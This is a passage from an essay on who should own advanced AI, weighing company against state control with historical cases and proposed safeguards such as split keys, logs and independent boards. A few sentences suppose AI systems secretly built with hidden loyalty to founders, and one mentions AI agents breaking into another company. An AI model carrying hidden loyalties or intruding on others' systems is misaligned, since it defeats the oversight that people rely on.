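Leaving advanced AI in private hands also concentrates power among people nobody elected. Ackerman says people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives should not depend on oligarchs. Even Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who helped blacklist Anthropic, shares some of this worry. According to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*, he opposed public shareholdings in September 2026 but also warned against giving too much power to a small group of AI executives.

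By the early 1800s, Britain's East India Company had roughly 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India for its shareholders. The British government allowed this and regulated the company with only partial success. After a major rebellion, Parliament ended company rule in 1858 and transferred power to the Crown, but Indians still could not vote their rulers out. Public ownership does not protect people who have no say in the government that holds it.

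An AI company might gain power without an army by becoming the only supplier of a service that hospitals, banks and ministries need, then threatening to withdraw it. It could also use its models to influence legislators or voters, or sell the armed forces systems secretly designed to serve its founders. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence, public or private, might gradually become a world government in practice. That would require an extraordinarily rapid advance and no effective rivals, but if it happened, the project alone would decide whether to return power to other people.

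A company can also sell its power to a government. An autocrat who can't build a surveillance system may be able to rent one, and an elected leader might offer a company protection from regulators in return for privileged access. Savage Minds' *Big Tech and Democracy*, a November 2026 essay that favours more public oversight, observes that the US government can use contracts, tax breaks and subsidies to get companies to do things the state cannot. Private ownership would then hide the use of public power from voters. The company might have to disclose less about what it had done than a government department would.

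Meyerson, a socialist and editor at large of The American Prospect, doubts that regulation alone can keep up with AI. He quotes Pope Leo XIV, who wrote that a handful of actors should not dictate decisions about digital platforms and algorithms, and that communities should share responsibility for them. Meyerson concludes that the public should own part of the industry. The Pope's words could support that proposal, but they could equally support the objection that a single state owner would concentrate power.

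### Who could stop each kind of holder

Whoever controls advanced AI is less dangerous if other people can remove them, see what their systems do, and resist them by force if necessary.

| | A private company | A national government |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the holder? | Directors and voting shareholders; the state, by law | Voters; legislators in some circumstances |
| Who can see what the system does? | Staff, invited evaluators, officials with legal powers | Staff, auditors, courts, and legislators with access to secrets |
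| Who commands force? | The state, unless the company has secretly gained control of its systems | The holder |

A company's owners can replace its leaders more quickly than voters can replace a president, but the formal power to do so may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they needed the staff's cooperation to make the dismissal last. If AI had been doing most of the research, the employees would have had much less influence, and the outcome might have depended on who controlled access to the AI systems.

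Shareholder votes don't spread control very widely either. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies. He compares the managers to elected representatives because investors choose where to put their money, though people without shares have no say.

Governments often have better formal rules on openness than companies do, but secrecy can defeat them. During the Manhattan Project, only a few congressional leaders knew the project existed, as Bostrom notes, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt died. A company can also keep its work secret, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was a separate company and was free to tell the public. If a single government department had run both, it could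 have classified the break-in.

The biggest difference between a company and a state is that the state commands force. If a company misuses its systems, the state can send inspectors or police, seize its machines and cut off its electricity, but nobody inside the country can do the same to the state. As long as ordinary governments remain stronger than AI companies, a corrupt government with exclusive control of advanced AI is therefore a harder danger to reverse than a corrupt company. This comparison changes if a company gains decisive power before the state reacts, or if it has secretly made the state's own weapons obey it.

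For this reason Bostrom prefers a "dual veto", in which the company and the government both have significant power and either can obstruct the other. This protects the public when the two disagree, but fails if they make a deal. In a crisis the government has the advantage because only it has an army. The veto can also block good decisions. A company that can resist an unlawful surveillance order may use the same lawyers to resist a necessary safety rule.

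### Whether a ban gives states less power

Prohibitionists answer instead that neither companies nor governments should have the systems. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that governments can already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and calls one more banned research programme "a drop in the bucket". The treaties it favours would also forbid governments to build superintelligence.

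The objection is right about the most dangerous power. A government that bans a system it doesn't have gains inspectors but no replacement for its soldiers, and inspectors are people who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. Exclusive public ownership also requires inspectors, but it gives the government the system as well. A ban therefore leaves the government with less power than ownership would, as long as the government obeys the ban itself.

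But the enforcement powers are larger than the phrase about the bucket suggests. The book's website says a ban need not be very invasive today because building a leading model takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It concedes that meaningful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if chips and methods keep improving, but says humanity need not let them improve. Scher and colleagues accept that preventing this means controlling chip design and research. The ban can spare ordinary computer users only by restricting scientists and manufacturers more.

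Another worry is that a worldwide ban would need a worldwide enforcer, which might become too powerful. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same site, acknowledges that a treaty would need real monitoring and strict enforcement, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents for checking compliance. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes conditional agreements under a "trust, but verify" regime, so that no country disarms alone. Under such a treaty, countries would keep their own armies and monitor one another, so no single body would have to govern them all.

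This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a world government, but it doesn't prevent cheating. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. A government that cheated on an AI ban in the same way could end up with the only advanced system, because the treaty would have kept everyone else from having one. That would concentrate power even more than open public ownership, under which people would at least know who had the system. A ban therefore gives states less power only if inspectors can catch signatories that cheat.

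Even a well-enforced ban would leave governments with any weaker AI that is useful for surveillance or policing.

### The American dispute of 2026

The argument over government shares in 2026 shows how hard it is to separate public ownership from the people in office. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a compulsory transfer of stock, while President Trump discussed voluntary stakes. When reporters pointed out the resemblance, Trump said that on economics the two had "certain things that aren't that far apart", according to Euronews (2026). His administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies through shares, warrants and golden shares, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited by Fortune (2026).

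Meyerson supports public co-ownership but rejects Trump's version of it, objecting to Trump himself and the way he acts. He thinks Trump takes stakes to increase his own control and prestige, and calls the result "self-magnifying socialism". He also notes that Trump hasn't raised the need for adequate regulation, one of Sanders's main reasons for wanting public shares. Wilkins and Tucker, who also favour public equity, defend government stakes in major companies and argue that critics of the deals overlook their "civic dividends".

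In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), the site's founder, Mike Masnick, combines both kinds of objection. He calls nationalizing industries a terrible idea in general and says Trump's demands for equity are worse than anything any Democrat has proposed. He suspects that OpenAI offered 5 per cent to avoid an attack. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants ten times that share and would make the transfer compulsory, so Masnick must be judging Trump's plan by how Trump seeks the shares and who would hold them. Masnick is still open to a careful debate about sharing AI's wealth.

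Most critics on the right reject public ownership no matter who governs. Cato Institute (2026) calls it a bad idea emerging on both left and right. The Competitive Enterprise Institute also ties the idea to both sides in its title, *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, and the R Street Institute rejects both equity stakes and full nationalization. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill but admitted that the idea appealed even to conservatives, according to Fortune. Samuel Hammond is more sympathetic, at least to a public share of the profits.

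Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, also objects to government shareholding because he expects it to lead to corruption, with companies and officials making deals in a "smoke-filled backroom". He would change the tax code instead. His argument applies to any politician who can help a company in which the government has invested.

Asking whether an objection would still hold under a different president helps show whether it is to the institution or to the incumbent. Someone who opposes a public stake under Trump but would accept the same stake, with the same rules, under Sanders is objecting to Trump. A conservative who trusts Trump with a stake can ask whether they would trust Sanders with it.

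Public ownership can outlast the government that created it, so the distinction is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose that in each presidential term there is a 10 per cent chance that the administration seriously abuses an AI system. Over five terms, the chance of at least one such abuse is about 41 per cent if the risks are independent. Supporters of public ownership who fear the present government therefore have reason to worry about future ones too. Schneier on Security's plan to nationalize failing AI companies relies on Congress for oversight but does not address what would happen if a president controlled the laboratories and ignored Congress.

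Defenders of state ownership can reasonably reply that the same argument would count against letting presidents control nuclear weapons, which they already do. But AI might let a president administer a city, monitor a newspaper or arrest a rival without anyone's help, which nuclear weapons can't do. The nuclear precedent is therefore less reassuring about domestic power than about foreign war.

### Which forms of ownership the objection reaches

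The objection is strongest where a government can both direct a powerful system and prevent anyone else from having one.

| Form | What the government could order | Who else in the country would have comparable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Nothing | Private developers |
| A veto over releases | Delays and refusals | Private developers, at least internally |
| Voting shares | Whatever its votes and directors can secure | Other private developers, unless it has stakes in all of them |
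| A public developer | Any use of its own system | Private developers |
| Takeover of one company | Any use of that company's systems | The company's rivals |
| A single national project | Any use of the project's systems | Nobody, if it absorbs the other developers |
| Exclusive public holding | Any use of the best systems | Nobody, lawfully |

These entries describe what the owner could do if the law set no further limits. A public developer such as the one that built Apertus is a minor concern while its models lag behind private ones. A government that takes over one company is more worrying, especially if it then uses regulation to weaken the company's competitors. Joint ownership by several states reduces the danger if no member can direct the system alone, but the country that hosts the computers could still send in its police.

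Officials could abuse a veto too. It doesn't let them command a model, but they could use it to keep a useful system from their opponents or demand favours from the developer. Voting shares across a whole industry are a greater danger. Fortune reports that Sanders said his bill would let the federal government block harmful decisions and press for helpful ones. A commission with half the votes in every large developer could usefully restrain executives, but a government that captured the commission would have influence over all those developers at once.

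The objection largely doesn't apply to income rights alone, because a dividend gives its recipient no power to direct a model. A president could not use non-voting shares in Anthropic to order surveillance or remove a safety restriction. Kim describes proposals to distribute AI profits through publicly held non-voting shares, and separate proposals for golden shares with a veto. Only the golden shares would give officials a new way to interfere with the company.

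Bloomberg's warning about corruption still applies, because a government that profits from a company may protect it from competitors or regulators. If Masnick is right about OpenAI's offer, a company might also give up shares under threat from officials. The government would then have gained the shares by using power it already had.

Income from AI could also make a government less dependent on its citizens if it replaced their taxes. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that relied heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic, partly because their governments could spend freely without taxing people much. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time and disputed that oil was the cause. Norway became rich from oil without losing its democracy. A heavy tax on AI companies would raise the same concern as public shares, because the government would still depend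 on AI income. Sanders hopes to draw $350 billion a year from his fund, which is only about 5 per cent of federal spending, so Washington would still need taxpayers for most of its revenue.

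## How a public steward could be constrained

A public body that owns advanced AI is a steward, rather than merely a new owner, only if somebody else can hold it to its purpose. The law that creates the body has to state what the AI is for, and give outsiders the right to see what the body does and the power to stop it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the United States' nuclear programme for almost three decades, showed how hard such a body is to restrain.

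### An agency that owned, promoted and regulated

The US Atomic Energy Commission already owned the country's nuclear fuel and ran its weapons programme when Congress directed it in 1954 to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and to protect the public from the plants' hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these two new duties were incompatible within one agency. They wrote as historians for the agency that later took over the safety work, but the record supports their conclusion.

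In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While officials were still reviewing the application, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The Commission refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, then granted a construction permit by three votes to one. One commissioner in the majority said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety "might delay a very important program". Congress responded in 1957 by making the panel's reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, but no dangerous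 release of radiation followed.

A more damaging dispute began with tests in Idaho in late 1970. In a small model of a reactor, the emergency cooling water escaped through the same broken pipe as the ordinary coolant. According to Walker and Wellock, the Commission kept the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, at a time when utilities wanted faster licences. In June 1971 it issued interim safety criteria. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account from the period, notes that every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could meet them, though Walker and Wellock add that some would have to run at lower temperatures. That month the Commission also cancelled experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory, where fuel rods had begun to swell and burst hundreds of degrees below the criteria's maximum temperature.

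The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the criteria. At first, even its main technical expert was unsure how the two common types of reactor differed. When members visited Oak Ridge, they found that the Commission's own specialists largely agreed with them. The laboratory's head of nuclear safety research had already protested about the cancelled experiments. Public hearings then took 135 days and led to small but important changes in the rules.

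One critic compared having the same agency promote and regulate nuclear power to letting a fox guard a henhouse. By 1974, supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate the two roles, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. President Ford signed a law separating them that October (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). In January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and weapons.

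The split did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when about half of a reactor's core melted. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The split also left the government judging the safety of its own weapons plants. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty. A state AI laboratory doing secret work would resemble Rocky Flats more than a commercial reactor, so a law creating an independent AI regulator has to cover the state's own laboratory.

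### Dividing the work and protecting the board

For an AI system, one body could hold title to the weights, a contractor or university could run the computers, and a regulator with its own budget could test the model and stop it. The regulator would then have no product to defend. Kalash similarly wants to keep public shareholdings separate from regulation, and would leave any board seats empty or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate.

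Dividing authority among separate bodies fails if they all answer to the same president, or if the regulator knows only what the operator tells it. It also creates more places for a warning to get lost, as happened before the Three Mile Island accident.

An independent board with staggered terms is meant to keep one leader from choosing everyone who directs the system, but short terms weaken this protection. If seven members serve seven years each and one term ends every year, a president appoints a majority within a single four-year term. The governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14 years, with one term ending every two years, so a one-term president should appoint only two of the seven. In practice, governors often leave early, and presidents appoint more.

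Presidents can also remove members or leave seats empty. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. The month before, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep dismissed members of two other independent boards out of office while they sued, although statutes protected them from removal without cause. Fixed terms could therefore protect members of an American AI board less than Congress intended.

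### Whether the public trust doctrine covers model weights

American law already lets the state manage some public property but not give it away. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than a thousand acres of lakebed in Chicago's harbour. Four years later it repealed the grant, but the railroad claimed it still owned the land. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the state, by four votes to three, in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892).

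In *Illinois Central Railroad Co.*, Justice Stephen Field wrote for the majority that the state held the lakebed in trust for its people to sail, trade and fish there. The state could grant parcels for wharves, or where the public would lose little, but it could not surrender control of a whole harbour, and it could revoke any grant that did so. His opinion is the best-known statement of the public trust doctrine, though Field admitted that he could cite no earlier case in which a court had held such a grant invalid. Justice George Shiras objected in dissent that if a state may grant small parcels, the legislature should decide how large a grant can be.

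By analogy, a steward could let a hospital use its model over the internet, but could not give one company a permanent, exclusive licence. Shiras's objection would apply here too, because judges would have to decide when a licence becomes a surrender. A court would also have to act before the transfer, because it could not reliably undo the copying of weights the way it undid the grant of a lakebed.

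The closest existing argument is about personal data. *The Public Trust in Data* (Huq, 2022) proposes that states and cities own their residents' data in trust, with courts able to review how officials use it. Huq argues that data resembles a harbour because it is most valuable as a whole and many people contribute to it. Unlike a harbour, data doesn't wear out with use, but he thinks the public trust doctrine is flexible enough to allow for this.

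Two parts of Huq's argument do not carry over to model weights. He says nobody has private property rights in the underlying facts, so a trust would take nothing from anyone. But a company's weights are probably trade secrets that the state would have to pay for, so the doctrine fits a model trained in a public laboratory much better than one seized from a company. Huq also wants private companies to keep physical custody of the data so that officials can't easily use it for repression. The public would lose this protection if the state stored the weights itself.

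American judges are unlikely to extend the doctrine to weights on their own. Huffman observes in *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public* that most courts have ignored calls to widen it beyond its traditional resources. A national AI laboratory would belong to the federal government, and Smith (2021) reports in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine of Illinois Central* that courts disagree about whether the doctrine applies to that government. The federal appeals court in Washington has held that it does not, but in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*, Blumm and Schaffer (2015) say they believe the court misread the 1892 case.

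Legislators could write a steward's duty to the public into law. *The Constitutional Public Trust Doctrine* (Manahan 2019) describes how courts in Hawaii, Pennsylvania and Washington have developed public trusts from their state constitutions. An AI trust would have to specify who may sue to enforce it. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Chicago residents who opposed building the Obama Presidential Center in a public park had no standing to bring their public trust claim in federal court.

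The trust would also have to list forbidden uses. The traditional doctrine mainly stops a government from giving an asset away, and a government could use a model to spy on its citizens without giving it away. The duty to keep assets such as harbours open to everyone would make little sense for a model that can design weapons.

### Public authorship of a system's principles

A steward could publish rules for what its model must refuse and who may override a refusal. Outsiders could then test the model against the rules, and officials could not quietly change its behaviour to suit themselves.

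In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a list of principles in ordinary language. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and developers train it on the improved versions. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles, and further training rewards answers of that kind.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects that a private company has no authority to write an AI's principles for everyone else. He thinks AI lacks legitimacy partly because nobody can follow its reasoning, and partly because it doesn't belong to any political community whose members argue about how to live together. Published principles help with the first problem, though they don't explain any particular decision. For the second, he proposes that citizens draft them through public hearings, citizens'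 assemblies and online consultations. Developers would be required, or given strong incentives, to train every frontier model in the jurisdiction on these principles, whether the model was public or private. He also proposes AI courts.

Abiri calls this a thought experiment, and he assumes that Constitutional AI works as its developers claim. Some evidence suggests that the public can do the drafting. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. But the participants had no power over Anthropic's products, so the experiment could not show whether a government would accept a publicly drafted text that restricted it.

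Kalash opposes giving governments any special power over what models produce, and wants rules on content to come from laws that apply to everyone. Abiri's document might qualify as such a law, since it would cover every developer. But a majority could use it to make every model in the country repeat the majority's opinions, so ordinary free speech rights would have to limit what the document could require.

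A steward could also evade the rules by training a second, secret version of the model. To make this harder, the steward could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could then check that a computer was running the approved version, but only if they knew the computer existed. The fingerprint would also still match if someone had trained a hidden loyalty into the model before it was approved.

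### Approvals, records and expiry dates

A steward could need approval from more than one branch of government for the most dangerous uses of its AI, such as cyberattacks or domestic surveillance. The United States has required something similar for national-security wiretaps since 1978, when Congress created a special court to review them. In its first three decades, the court rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications, though it required changes to some others. It normally heard only from the government. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some communications without going to the court, and *The New York Times* revealed this more than four years later.

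Logs would make such a bypass easier to find. A log could record who asked for each use, who approved it, which version of the model ran and what it did. If each entry contained a fingerprint of the one before, anyone with an earlier copy of the log could detect later changes. Copies should therefore go at once to a court and to the legislature's auditors. A log would still not cover a model that somebody ran on another machine.

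Legislators also need the power to act on what they read. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress who knew about the secret wiretaps, wrote to the vice president by hand because secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. He could do little more than keep a copy of his letter. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) calls what was missing "authoritative corrigibility", a way for evidence of a mistake to reach a body that can order a correction.

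Opposition parties have the strongest motive to look for abuse, so their representatives should be able to see the logs without the government's permission. If ministers use the model to draft laws and test arguments, opposition parties could also use it on equal terms, through an operator that keeps their questions private. However, a politician might leak a secret or exaggerate a fault to win votes.

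Outside researchers are less partisan, and the Union of Concerned Scientists showed how much they can find. They need a legal right of access, so that they don't depend on an invitation as the embedded evaluators at AI companies now do. If a model is dangerous, a court or the regulator should vet the researchers, because the steward could choose friendly ones.

An expiry date would end the steward's authority unless legislators voted to renew it. Three surveillance powers in the Patriot Act lapsed this way in March 2020, although agents could keep using them in investigations that had already begun. But a national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force, because presidents can renew it every year without Congress. An AI law should therefore leave renewal to the legislature, and specify whether the steward must delete or lock away the weights if its authority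 ends.

### An emergency request

A public steward might hold a model that can find and exploit flaws in almost any computer network. Engineers could encrypt the model's weights and split the key into five parts, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Any three parts would unlock the weights, but two would reveal nothing about the key. The steward's board, the university that runs the machines, the regulator, a court and the legislature's auditors would hold one part each, and the president would hold none.

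One winter morning, hackers working for a foreign state cut off electricity to several American cities. The president asks the steward to find the flaws in the power companies' software, break into the attackers' servers abroad, and enter any American computer the attackers might be using, without telling its owner. The law requires a written request that names a responsible official, the targets, the legal basis and an end time.

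The board's duty officer can approve the first task at once, because the power companies have agreed to it. The attack on foreign servers needs approval from a majority of the board and from congressional leaders of both parties. The board and the leaders allow it for 72 hours and exclude hospital networks. Entering American computers needs approval from the board and a judge. The judge refuses because the request doesn't specify which computers officials would enter or limit what they may copy.

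She offers to consider a narrower request. In 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove malicious software from hundreds of private computers without warning the owners first, so there is a lawful way to do part of this work.

The log records the request, every vote with its reasons, the model's fingerprint, and each command and result. The court and the auditors receive copies within minutes. An engineer may refuse to start any unapproved task, and the law protects her from dismissal for refusing.

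The judge might be wrong to refuse, and her refusal might prolong the blackout, so the law should let the president appeal to three other judges within hours. If they also refuse, the refusal is final unless the legislature changes the law.

If the president ignores the refusal, he can dismiss the board and appoint temporary members, who would hand over their part of the key. The dismissed members can sue, but the case may take weeks. The president can order the university's engineers to go ahead, and if they refuse, he can send armed officers to the data centre. The officers would find an encrypted file and still need two more parts of the key.

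If each of the five keyholders has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to such pressure, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 6 per cent. The arrangement also works quickly in a lawful emergency. If each keyholder has a 90 per cent chance of being available within an hour, the chance of reaching at least three is about 99 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if the law required all five.

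The first estimate is optimistic, because one arrest could frighten all the others, and in this case the board has already given in. But officials do sometimes refuse together. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, would not certify that the secret wiretapping programme was legal. When the White House renewed it without his signature, Comey, the FBI director and other officials prepared to resign, and President Bush agreed to change the programme.

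### What would still bind a government that broke the law

The table assumes that the executive has stopped obeying the law but that other officials have not.

| Safeguard | What remains if the executive ignores it |
|---|---|
| Separate regulator and independent board | Members can sue and warn the public, but cannot stop the model by themselves |
| Published principles | A refusal trained into the model, until someone trains it out |
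| Approval by several branches, in law only | A refusal on paper |
| Approval by several branches, with a split key | A locked model, until enough keyholders give in |
| Logs copied to other institutions | Evidence of everything up to the moment the logging stops |
| Access for the opposition and researchers | What they have already learned |
| Expiry date, in law only | Grounds for a lawsuit |
| Expiry date built into the machines | Machines that stop when their last authorisation runs out |
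| Public trust | A court judgment that somebody has to carry out |

Only the physical safeguards restrain the executive directly, and they have gaps. The university must unlock the model to run it, so the best time to copy the weights would be during the 72 hours of the approved operation. Some chips keep data encrypted while they work on it, but researchers with physical access have broken several of these protections. The data centre should therefore not be on a military base, and the people who guard it should not take orders from the officials who ask to use the model.

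A split key also protects only one model. A president with enough chips and engineers could train another, or demand one from a private company if companies were still allowed to have such models. A machine that stops without fresh authorisation could also fail in an emergency if an attack cut it off from the people who renew that authorisation.

An allied country could hold one part of the key, since the president could not arrest its judges. But many legislators would refuse to give a foreign court any say over national defence, and the ally might use its part to bargain. If all the keyholders live in the president's country, a president willing to imprison them will probably get three parts eventually. The delay gives soldiers, judges and voters time to resist, but it would help much less if AI had already replaced most of the people who could refuse an order.
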